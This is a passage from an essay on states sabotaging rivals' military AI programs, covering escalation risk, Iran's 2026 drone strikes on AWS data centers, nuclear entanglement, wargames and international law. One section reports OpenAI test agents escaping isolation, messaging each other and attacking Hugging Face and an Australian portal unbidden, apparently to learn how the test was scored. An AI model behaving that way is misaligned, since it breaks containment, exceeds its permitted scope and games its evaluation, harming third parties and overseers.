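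Undetected sabotage may suit the saboteur. If the owner decides that AI can't find submarines, it may cancel A, and nobody will retaliate. But the owner has learned nothing about what its rival will tolerate. It may start again when a better kind of model appears, and other countries will have no reason to hold back. MAIM depends on governments expecting sabotage, so a long series of secret successes would do little to establish it.

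The saboteur could announce what it had done, but this would help the rival find and repair the damage and look for similar attacks elsewhere. A government with three separate ways into the rival's network might reveal one and keep the other two secret. The rival wouldn't know whether the others existed, however, and might conclude that it had fixed the problem.

Revealing an old operation does the saboteur less harm than revealing a current one. In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy interprets the exposure of fast16 as a display of American power. That interpretation is speculative, since a private company published the analysis that exposed fast16. Still, the news could make governments wonder what newer malware is doing to their calculations. A navy that worried about this might repeat all its training runs on separate computers,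 so the fear alone could slow A down. The fear would also give the navy a reason to improve its defenses.

Israel avoided the secrecy problem in 2025 by claiming the killings and threatening any scientist who took up the work. But threats that scare scientists may not deter their government. An engineer can refuse to join a weapons program even as the government becomes more determined to have one, and the government can offer more money and guards until someone else accepts. An open threat also gives up deniability, which was the main reason to choose a covert attack.

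A government that already expects attacks may also mistake an unexplained death or a computer failure for one, and retaliate against a country that did nothing. In June 2026 the Iranian AI researcher Ali Ahsanian, who had once worked with Iran's defense ministry, died in Nice. Iranian state media accused the Mossad, although the authorities hadn't published a cause of death, according to *The Mystery of the Death in France of the Iranian "AI Pioneer"* (Ben Ari, 2026). There is no public proof that anyone killed him.

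Barnett and Scher also point out that threats of sabotage can restrain AI projects only if the projects are protected well enough to keep out thieves and terrorists, but not so well that rival states can't see their progress and interfere. No government would choose to leave its defenses at that level. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most, and the top priority was a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of critical AI assets. Such a strategy would have the same weakness as the sabotage it was meant to prevent, because a government can't punish an attack that it mistakes for a fault in its own software.

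## Whether an attack on shared infrastructure would stay limited

A saboteur can decide how much damage to attempt, but the victim decides how to respond. Sabotage of an AI program could lead to a wider war in several ways:

- *Harm to bystanders.* The attack cuts off banks or hospitals that use the same building, and their government feels it has to retaliate.
- *Mistaken attribution.* The victim blames the wrong country, or takes an accident for an attack.
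- *Harm to nuclear command.* The attack damages a system that also carries nuclear warnings or orders, and the victim thinks a nuclear strike is coming.
- *Pressure to strike first.* Each side attacks because it expects the other to.

The first two dangers are greatest for Program C, the network-breaker, because it could run in a commercial cloud, where thousands of customers rent space on the same computers. The third is greater for Program A, the submarine-finder, and Program B, the launcher-tracker, which depend on military sensors and communications.

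### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires (quoted in Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict.

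AWS divides each region into at least three *availability zones*, groups of data centers with their own power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. This works well against accidents, which rarely disable two zones at once. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, and the remaining one could not handle the full load. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists some of the services that reported disruptions, including three large banks, two payments companies and the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem.

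AWS immediately warned that recovery would take a long time. At the end of April it still could not support customers' applications in Bahrain or the UAE and had stopped billing for them, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In September it gave up on restoring access to its Bahrain region, where a second zone had failed in April, and to one of the three UAE zones. In a notice quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the company said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers had moved to other regions by then. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some of those who had not moved lost their data permanently.

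Much less is known about the military effect. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. AWS would not comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor cited by Tom's Hardware, said the government keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data.

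A government that attacked C in such a building could expect similar results. The banks would go offline, while C's operators might restart a saved copy elsewhere within hours, possibly in another country. After the March strikes, AWS advised customers to recover their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. If C moved from the Gulf to Germany, a second strike on it would be an attack on a NATO member.

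### How the list of targets grew

On March 11, a missile hit a Tehran building belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank with historical links to the Iranian military. NDTV calls the building a data center and says American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), a Reuters report, calls it an administrative building. Iran's military command said the attack was forcing it to target banks and economic interests connected with the United States and Israel. Two days later, a drone hit Dubai's financial center and caused minor damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

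At the end of March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 American technology companies, which it accused of helping to assassinate Iranians (bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026)). Another drone struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. An Iranian general then published satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction for OpenAI and its partners, and said Iran would strike it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The April truce followed four days later, so it is hard to tell whether the threat restrained anyone.

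By July the two sides were fighting again. On July 21 the Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) notes that the Guard described the attack as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. AWS did not confirm any damage, and the claim was easy to make because the Bahrain region had been out of service since April.

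These events happened during an open war, so they can't show that sabotage in peacetime would start one, but they do cast doubt on the idea that attacks would follow an agreed order. Hendrycks and colleagues put threats against assets unrelated to AI at the top of their escalation ladder, above attacks on data centers. But Iran attacked data centers in the first days of the war, in response to air strikes that had little to do with AI. Each side could also present its latest target as legitimate by pointing to a military connection, which banks and cloud companies nearly always have.

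### Systems that serve both nuclear and ordinary war

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, analyzed a more dangerous kind of sharing in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Nuclear and conventional forces are *entangled* when they depend on the same satellites, radars or communications, or when conventional weapons can threaten those systems. For example, the American satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch would give the first warning of a nuclear attack, and they also help American forces shoot down conventional missiles in a regional war. China would therefore have a good reason to attack them even if it did not intend to use nuclear weapons.

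Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. In the first, *misinterpreted warning*, the United States assumes China is blinding it in order to launch a nuclear strike. The second involves what he calls the *damage-limitation window*. American plans for a nuclear war include destroying enemy missiles before launch and intercepting others in flight, and both depend on good information. If conventional attacks were steadily cutting off that information, American leaders might feel they had to act before they lost the option. The third is ordinary crisis instability, in which a government fears it will soon be unable to retaliate at all.

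A spy and a saboteur break into a network in much the same way. Engineers who find foreign software in an early-warning system may not be able to tell whether it is there to copy data or to shut the system down. Acton warns that the victim could mistake spying for the start of a destructive attack.

Sabotaging A or B could easily affect entangled systems. Suppose A's data travel over a military communications satellite that also carries orders to nuclear forces. Britain might jam the satellite's signals only to stop A from tracking British submarines, but A's owner would see interference with its command of its nuclear weapons. The seabed microphones near the owner's coast also warn of foreign submarines hunting the owner's missile boats. If they suddenly failed, the owner might conclude that such a hunt had begun.

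C is less likely to share equipment with nuclear forces, because governments usually keep nuclear command networks apart from the commercial cloud. The electricity supply is more likely to be shared. One of the overt attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe disables a power plant near a data center, and military bases often draw on the same civilian grid. The bases have backup generators, but a commander who lost outside power during a crisis would not know at first that the target was a data center 30 kilometers away.

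Nuclear-armed states have warned that they might respond to attacks of this kind with nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to enemy action against critical state or military sites, "disruption of which would undermine nuclear forces response actions". (The quotation is from the official translation of the 2020 version, which had the same condition.) The Russian term for the enemy's action is broad enough to include a cyberattack. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities" among those that might lead to a nuclear response. The Biden administration's 2022 review had no such list and referred instead to "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

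An attack on C in a commercial data center would not meet the Russian condition, and it would probably be too minor to meet the American one. Jamming A's satellite could meet both. The saboteur would also have to guess which satellites carry nuclear orders, since governments don't publish this.

The Iran war offers a milder example. According to Antena 3's *Iranul anunță distrugerea unui radar de avertizare timpurie al armatei SUA*, the Revolutionary Guard said in November 2026 that it had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Bahrain in response to an American air attack on a telecommunications tower. Neither the United States nor Bahrain immediately confirmed the claim. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so Washington had no reason to think that a nuclear strike would follow. If China destroyed a similar radar, American officers would have to consider within minutes whether a nuclear strike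 would follow.

### When striking first looks safer

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two governments that both want peace can still end up at war. Each fears a surprise attack and knows that the other does too, which makes an attack seem more likely.

Fear of a rival's attack can give a government reason to attack first. Suppose the government loses nothing if there is peace, 40 units if it attacks first, and 100 units if its rival does. If *q* is the chance that the rival will attack, waiting has an expected loss of 100*q*, so the government does better to attack first once *q* is above 40 percent.

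C could lower that threshold, because it works best against an opponent that hasn't yet patched its networks or found the intruder. If a surprise cyberattack could cripple the rival enough to limit the government's loss from going first to 10, the government would have a reason to attack whenever the chance of being attacked was above 10 percent. The rival can do the same calculation. Sabotaging C might also lead its owner to use it at once for fear of losing it.

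Resilience weakens the incentive to strike first. If good backups cut a government's loss from being attacked first from 100 to 50, while its loss from striking first stayed at 40, striking first would make sense only if the chance of being attacked were above 80 percent. Mazarr's case for resilience is therefore strong even if some states keep sabotaging each other, because resilience gives the victims time to think.

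### When an accident looks like sabotage

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, a large, coordinated group of intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. The intruders did not behave like ordinary thieves. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without human help.

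METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which no one at OpenAI had chosen as a target. METR's investigators thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored.

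OpenAI had most of the evidence on its own computers, yet it took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents as the likely culprits. A foreign government would not have had that evidence. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company that was training a model for the military, Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American network. It might have had to decide how to respond before OpenAI knew what had happened.

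OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal in 2026. Australia is a close ally of the United States, so its officials had little reason to suspect an American attack and could ask what had happened. Chinese or Russian officials would be more suspicious, particularly after public proposals to sabotage rivals' AI projects, and might not believe that the agents had acted on their own.

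The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have planned might shorten the delay. Companies could back up their explanations by keeping tamper-proof records of what their agents do and giving each agent an identifier that a victim could trace. A foreign government would still have to believe the records, and might be more likely to if an independent group had access to them before the incident.

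Confirming a physical attack also takes time. In its first notice about the March strikes, AWS said only that objects had hit one of its data centers, and it later confirmed that they were drones. Those strikes happened during an open war. After a data center fire in peacetime, investigators might need weeks to rule out a faulty battery as the cause.

### What people do in wargames and surveys

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear crises, so they study how people behave in simulated ones. The largest study on cyberattacks and nuclear command is *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer (2023). In their wargame, 580 players, divided into groups, played the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some groups were told that they had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, some that their own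 system might be vulnerable, some both, and some neither. Schneider and her colleagues compared the groups' decisions.

Players who had a way into the rival's system and trusted that access planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. This effect was more serious than that of fearing a cyberattack, which did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost control of them. Some players who knew their own system was vulnerable responded by letting commanders fire without further orders, or by automating part of the launch process.

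This suggests that an overconfident owner of C is more dangerous than a panicking victim, though a victim would still take some risks. If Britain suspected that C could block its launch order, it might give its submarine commanders more freedom to fire, which would help against C but also raise the chance of an unauthorized launch. The result also weakens one argument against sabotage, that a government would respond to any intrusion near its nuclear forces by firing at once.

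Wargames are limited evidence of how leaders would act in a real crisis. The players' choices put no real cities at risk, and few participants in such studies have led a country. The players also had a description of the cyberattack, whereas real leaders might have only a blank screen and conflicting reports. Schneider and her colleagues call the study *quasi-experimental* because the groups differed in ways the researchers could not fully control.

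In an earlier study, *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed Americans about a hypothetical attack on the United States. They varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means but kept the damage comparable. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after the cyberattack, even when they considered the damage equally serious. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a *firebreak*, after the cleared strips that stop forest fires from spreading.

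If leaders react as those respondents did, a government that wanted to stop C should hack it rather than bomb it, even if both would do the same damage. But ordinary Americans don't decide whether to retaliate, and a president would hear from generals and intelligence agencies as well as voters. The respondents also knew who the attacker was. In a real case, people who weren't sure might be more cautious, or might blame the country they already disliked.

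### Why most cyber operations have not led to war

The historical record is more reassuring than Acton's analysis. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists*, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. Only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals had any, and most incidents were mild. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared 1,841 cyberattacks with more than 26,000 conventional military operations during the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on events on the battlefield.

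Governments have sometimes chosen cyberattacks to avoid something worse. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump approved air strikes but called them off at the last minute. The United States instead attacked Iranian military computers, including a database that the Revolutionary Guard used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Stuxnet is closer to the sabotage of an AI program, and Iran did not respond to it with military force. Iranian hackers did attack American banks from 2011 to 2013, and American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Many analysts see these attacks as partly a reply to Stuxnet. If so, Iran retaliated against companies that had nothing to do with the sabotage, but the conflict stayed in cyberspace.

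Even if none of 110 incidents led to war, the risk could be as high as about 2.7 percent per incident (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). A state that carried out 30 attacks, each with a 2 percent risk of war, would have about a 45 percent chance of causing at least one. The real risk is probably far lower, because hackers have attacked foreign governments many times since 2011 without starting a war. But most of those operations aimed to spy or harass, and very few tried to destroy a project that a nuclear-armed rival considered vital.

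Whether past cyberattacks are a good guide also depends on why they stayed limited. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan (2019) argue that cyberattacks are poorly suited to escalation. A hacker may need months to get into a particular network, the effects are uncertain and usually temporary, and a government that wants to retaliate quickly may have no access to anything important. A working version of C would weaken all these limits, because it could find new flaws within hours and attack many networks at once. So the record is good evidence about attempts to sabotage C with today's methods, but much weaker evidence about how C's owner could retaliate.

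For A and B, the record supports expecting quiet attacks on training data or software to stay limited. It gives no reason to expect the same of missile strikes or satellite jamming, the attacks most likely to affect entangled systems.

### Remote sites and declared ladders in a commercial cloud

To limit escalation, MAIM's supporters mainly propose building AI data centers far from cities and telling rivals in advance which attacks to expect. Both remedies were meant for large, separate AI projects and are harder to apply to a narrow AI program that rents space in a commercial cloud.

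Much of the harm in the Gulf came from the loss of services, which would have been the same if the buildings had been in the desert. If AWS moved a whole region there, a strike on it would still close the banks. Cloud companies also have reasons to keep their buildings close together. Chan notes that AWS places all the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can move between them almost instantly.

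Land outside a city can also be close to other targets. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. Iran could present a strike on Stargate UAE as an attack on the base, and the United States might respond as if it were one.

The UAE is now likely to spread its planned 26-square-kilometer AI campus over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It is also considering air defenses, underground halls and mountain sites for military data. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against this kind of hardening for AI projects. The choice is understandable for a country that has just been bombed, and it might limit harm to civilians, because military data stored inside a mountain would no longer share a building with bank data. But it would leave an attacker with fewer options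 between hacking and very large bombs.

A declared escalation ladder would work less well for attacks on cloud infrastructure because so many people would have to understand it. If China damaged an American company's data center in Bahrain to stop C, the company's engineers would see the failure first, then customers in many countries. Beijing might have explained its ladder to Washington, but Bahrain and the customers' governments would have to decide how to respond without having heard that explanation. A precise warning would also give C's owner a reason to move the program.

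The ladder would be more useful as a list of targets that states should not attack. Two governments could promise not to attack commercial clouds as long as neither ran offensive military AI in them. Gorman described how the United States keeps classified work in separate facilities, which shows that such separation is possible, though the American purpose is secrecy. If C ran only in a military building, a saboteur could attack it without cutting off a hospital's cloud services, and the victim would find it easier to believe that the attack was limited.

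C's owner would give up a good hiding place by agreeing to this. It might still agree to protect its own banks and cloud companies, especially if its economy depended on them more than its rival's did. Compliance would be hard to check, because cloud companies promise their customers privacy and often can't see what they are running. In a crisis, the owner could also copy C back into a commercial cloud within hours. A rival that suspected this would again have to choose between leaving C alone and attacking a data center full of other people's computers.

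## Whether international law permits such attacks

A promise not to attack commercial clouds would add to rules that governments have already accepted. One part of international law determines whether a state may use force against another. A second part determines what it may hit during an armed conflict and binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a government that starts an illegal war can still choose lawful targets.

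### Using force in peacetime

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state. The Security Council may authorize force to deal with a threat to peace, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto, so it won't authorize an attack on any of their programs. The only other exception is self-defense, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs".

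Read strictly, those words would require Britain to wait until a rival had attacked. Many governments accept a right to act a little sooner and trace it to an incident in 1837, when British militia crossed the Niagara River and sent the *Caroline* over the falls. The small steamer had been serving Canadian rebels from the American side. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming", leaving no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

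Lawyers disagree about how literally to take this. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) describes two versions of the test. The first requires that the enemy's attack be about to happen. The second allows force against a more distant attack, but only if the defender has reached its last window of opportunity to avert it. According to Middle East Eye's summary of his analysis, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic says the second version also requires the enemy to have both the intent and the capability to attack. He considers purely preventive force unlawful.

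The best argument for a wider right of self-defense is that a state that waits can lose the chance to defend itself. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) applies this argument to nuclear weapons, saying that once an avowed enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, it may be too late to stop it. The argument against is that nearly every state fears some rival's future weapons, so if that fear were enough to justify an attack, little of Article 2(4)'s ban on force would remain.

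Even the last-window test would rarely permit sabotaging Program A, the submarine-finder. Britain would probably still have years to negotiate or buy decoys even if it discovered A only during its sea trials, so it would not have reached its last window. This is true even if sabotage would no longer work after training, because the test concerns the last chance to avert an attack by any means. Britain would also need evidence that the rival meant to attack.

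Britain's legal case would be much stronger in a crisis, if the rival's attack submarines were closing in on British missile submarines. Jamming the rival's data links might then be lawful self-defense, but it would also be most dangerous at that point.

### The precedents of Osiraq and Iran

After Israel's preventive bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487*, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and found that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States, which voted in favor, argued that a country's capacity to injure or even destroy another does not by itself justify defensive force, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*.

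The resolution relied partly on Iraq's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its acceptance of inspections, so someone defending sabotage could argue that A is different because no inspectors would be watching it. But no treaty forbids A, so its owner would have broken no promise that Britain could cite. Few governments protested when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Their silence may not show that opinion had shifted, because Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018 and so had made no legal claim for them to accept or reject.

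The strikes on Iran reopened the legal debate over preventive attacks. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) reports that Israel and the United States claimed anticipatory and collective self-defense (the defense of an ally) in June 2025 letters to the UN, and concludes that neither claim justified the attack. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, D'Alessandra says the argument that this was the last chance to act depended on whether Iran was assembling a bomb at the time.

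In 2026 the American government mostly avoided the question of imminence. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that the United States and Israel had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. In his view, a state already in such a conflict does not have to show before each new operation that an attack is imminent.

Just Security objects that President Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over. It also objects, more importantly for AI, that Rubinstein borrows the test for when the laws of war apply. That threshold is very low, and capturing a single soldier may be enough to meet it. If meeting it also removed the need to justify new attacks, China or the United States could use a brief clash between their patrol ships as an excuse to bomb the other's data centers.

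The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, writing in Just Security, think Israel's best argument in 2026 was that an Iranian attack was ongoing and that Israel had a last window of opportunity to act. But D'Alessandra quotes them as doubting that this argument was good enough, partly because the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program and made the danger less imminent. A government that sabotaged A repeatedly would face the same difficulty. If its first attack delayed A by two years, it could hardly claim a month later that only a second attack would stop A in time.

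### Could building AI be an act of war?

Under the UN Charter, a state claiming self-defense has to show an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. Hendrycks and Khoja apply a different test when they claim that a bid for AI dominance could count as an act of war.

The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes invasion, bombardment and blockade, as TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* notes. Training an AI model on a state's own territory does not resemble any of these acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found no general rule limiting a state's armaments, apart from limits the state has accepted. Ten years later, the court declined to treat possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself. It is hard to describe developing an unfinished AI model as an attack if possessing a finished nuclear weapon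 is not one.

Hendrycks and Khoja's claim is wrong about current law, but they could reply that the 1974 list is not exhaustive and that the law can change. States can create new customary law by acting in a certain way and accepting it as lawful. A supporter could also make a last-window argument, that a superintelligence might leave its builder's rivals no later chance to defend themselves. This argument would be far stronger if the builder had announced that it meant to subjugate them.

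A narrow program could amount to an armed attack only through what its owner did with it. Britain might lose its whole deterrent to Program A, the submarine-tracker, but only if the rival used it to sink British submarines. Following them in international waters is not an armed attack. Program B, the launcher-tracker, would be no more unlawful than the spy satellites that states already tolerate. Training Program C, the network-breaker, would not be an armed attack, but using it to shut down a power grid could well be one if people died.

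MAIM could violate the prohibition on threats even if nobody carries out any sabotage. The International Court of Justice concluded in 1996 that a stated readiness to use force is unlawful if the use of force itself would be unlawful. A government that announced it would bomb any data center training an AI to find submarines at a superhuman level would therefore probably break Article 2(4), even if the threat worked. Resolution 487 likewise called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof".

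Governments could try to change this by treaty. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its members take "Protective Actions" against a superintelligence project if these were necessary and proportionate, and members would agree not to regard them as aggression. But the draft also covers projects in countries that have not joined, and a treaty can't remove the rights of a state that never accepted it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' obligations under the Charter would also prevail over any conflicting obligations under the agreement. The draft would not cover a navy's project to build A, because that is not a superintelligence project.

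### When hacking counts as force

A missile strike on a data center is plainly a use of force, but much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is less overt. The usual starting point for classifying cyber operations is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by international lawyers, commissioned by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Under its test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. Stuxnet physically broke centrifuges, so there is a strong case that it was a use of force. Corrupting A's recordings so that it learns badly would break nothing, and most lawyers would probably not consider it a use of force.

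France takes a broader view. In 2019 its defense ministry said that breaking into military systems to weaken French defenses could count as a use of force even without physical damage. If A belonged to France, the French government could apply this reasoning to the hidden corruption of A's training data.

The International Court of Justice holds that a state may use force in self-defense only against an armed attack, a term it reserves for the gravest uses of force. The United States has long claimed that any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defense. If a saboteur burned out a few servers, the victim might therefore have a right to respond with force under the American rule but not under the court's.

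An act that falls short of force can still be *unlawful intervention*, which means coercing another state over something it has the right to decide for itself, such as its defense policy. Stealing A's plans would not normally coerce anyone. Secretly wrecking A is harder to classify. Some lawyers think coercion requires pressure on a government to change its mind, which is impossible if the government never learns of the attack. Others think taking away the government's control over its own policy is enough. Sabotage that openly pressures the rival to stop, as MAIM's supporters intend, is coercion on either view.

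| Peacetime act | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
| Copying A's plans | No general ban on spying, though it breaks the victim's own laws |
| Secretly corrupting A's training data | Usually below force; possibly unlawful intervention |
| Hacking a cooling system until servers burn | Force, if the damage is serious |
| Bombing the building | Force, and normally an armed attack |
| Threatening to bomb it | An unlawful threat, unless the bombing would be self-defense |

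Many governments think a damaging intrusion can violate sovereignty even without coercion. Britain said in 2018 that it did not recognize a separate rule like this for cyber operations, which would make it easier for Britain to legally defend covert sabotage of a rival's AI project.

Britain might also excuse sabotage below the level of force by pleading *necessity*. It would have to show that sabotage was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously harm an equally essential interest of the other state. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain enough. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so Britain would have a better argument for hacking A than for bombing it. The argument would still probably fail if Britain could protect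 itself with decoys instead.

### What an attacker may hit during a war

Once an armed conflict exists, the main targeting rules come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52(2), an object is a *military objective* if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian, and nobody may deliberately attack them.

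Britain, China and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but they are bound by customary law, which comes from states' general practice and includes much the same targeting rules. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the Pentagon accepts the definition in Article 52(2) in its manual.

An otherwise lawful attack must satisfy two further rules. Under *proportionality*, the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under *precautions*, the attacker must do what is feasible to avoid or reduce that harm, for example by choosing another weapon or time of day.

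### One military model in a commercial data center

Suppose a hostile army runs C on 200 of a commercial data center's 10,000 servers, and the rest serve banks and hospitals. The data center is a military objective if C is helping the army fight. A contract between the army and the cloud company wouldn't be enough to make it one, because the army must actually be using this building or planning to. Having trained C there last year wouldn't be enough either. An attacker that waited until training had finished could therefore lose its legal target as well as its chance to stop the project.

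In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian. Just Security argues that Iran therefore could not justify its strikes on Amazon's data centers as a way to find out how the centers supported the enemy, because an attacker has to establish that before it fires. Nobody has shown publicly that any military was using those buildings. Vincent Boulanin, an arms researcher quoted in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), thinks one of them was very likely purely civilian, which would make the strike on it unlawful. The digital rights group SMEX argues that data centers should not be considered lawful targets, though the existing definition of a lawful target does not exempt them.

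If the building is a military objective, governments disagree about whether damage to the other 9,800 servers would count in the proportionality assessment. The United States and Israel think it would not, because they treat an object that an attacker cannot divide as military in its entirety. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks it would. On either view, an attacker must count the foreseeable deaths of patients whose hospital loses its systems, but not the inconvenience to customers who can't use their banking app.

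The expected advantage might be small. If C's operators could restart a copy elsewhere within three hours, the attacker would gain only those three hours, which would be hard to justify if the attack also damaged a hospital's computer systems. The advantage would be much greater if C were attacking the country's air defenses at the time and its operators had no copy ready.

The duty to take precautions may require the attacker to hack the 200 servers instead of bombing all 10,000, if hacking would work. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that when technology makes further precautions feasible, armed forces that have it must meet a higher legal standard. A state with its own version of C might therefore find it harder to justify a missile strike.

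C's owner must also protect civilians from the effects of attacks as far as feasible, which it could do by keeping military systems out of shared buildings. South Korea has a separate data center for its armed forces. An owner that hid C among hospital servers might break this rule, but the attacker would still have to take harm to the patients into account.

The target's location may again raise the question of whether force is lawful at all. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that self-defense gives a state no right to strike targets such as a gas complex or a hotel in countries that have not attacked it. If C's owner rented servers in Germany, its enemy could not bomb them merely because C was a military objective. Some governments, including that of the United States, claim an exception when the host country is unwilling or unable to stop the threat, but many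 others reject it. Germany could probably stop the threat by telling the cloud company to switch C off.

### Whether data is an object

The law of war protects civilian objects, including servers, but states disagree about whether it also protects the data on them, which a hacker could erase without damaging the machines. The Tallinn Manual reports that most of its experts thought data was not an object because it can't be seen or touched. Israel takes the same view, while France considers civilian content data, such as personal records, protected.

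The dispute over whether data is an object would not protect C's military model, which an attacker may disable on either view, but it does affect the hospital records stored beside it. If data is an object, deliberately erasing those records is an attack on a civilian object, and losing them by accident counts as damage. If it is not, their loss counts only when it leads to harm such as a patient's injury. Lawyers also disagree about whether a computer that stops working without physical damage has been harmed. A government could therefore call wiping a hospital network lawful under one reading and a war crime under another.

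### A researcher at home

Article 51(3) of the Protocol protects civilians from attack unless they take "a direct part in hostilities", and only for as long as they do. This rule is also customary law. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC concluded that designing weapons is generally not direct participation, because someone else still has to use them. A civilian who improves C at home is therefore not a lawful target, however valuable her work is. If she guides C through an enemy's network during an attack, she loses her protection while she does so.

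Some of the ICRC's experts doubted whether the rule could protect someone whose knowledge might decide a war, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War. The United States has not accepted all of the guidance and considers a wider range of factors. A government at war could try to use either point to justify attacking A's chief designer, but most weapons researchers are not nearly that important.

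Unlike civilians, members of the armed forces may generally be attacked even off duty. An enemy could target a naval officer who works on A while she is asleep at home, though it must still consider her family and neighbors. Her civilian colleague keeps her protection at home but runs the risk at work that an enemy will lawfully bomb the building. A could therefore have more targetable staff than C, whose researchers might nearly all work for private companies.

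These targeting rules do not apply in peacetime. Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing, and sending agents to kill someone in another country also violates that country's sovereignty. To justify secretly killing A's chief designer, a government would need a valid claim of self-defense. Neither her naval rank nor her work on an unfinished AI system would provide one.
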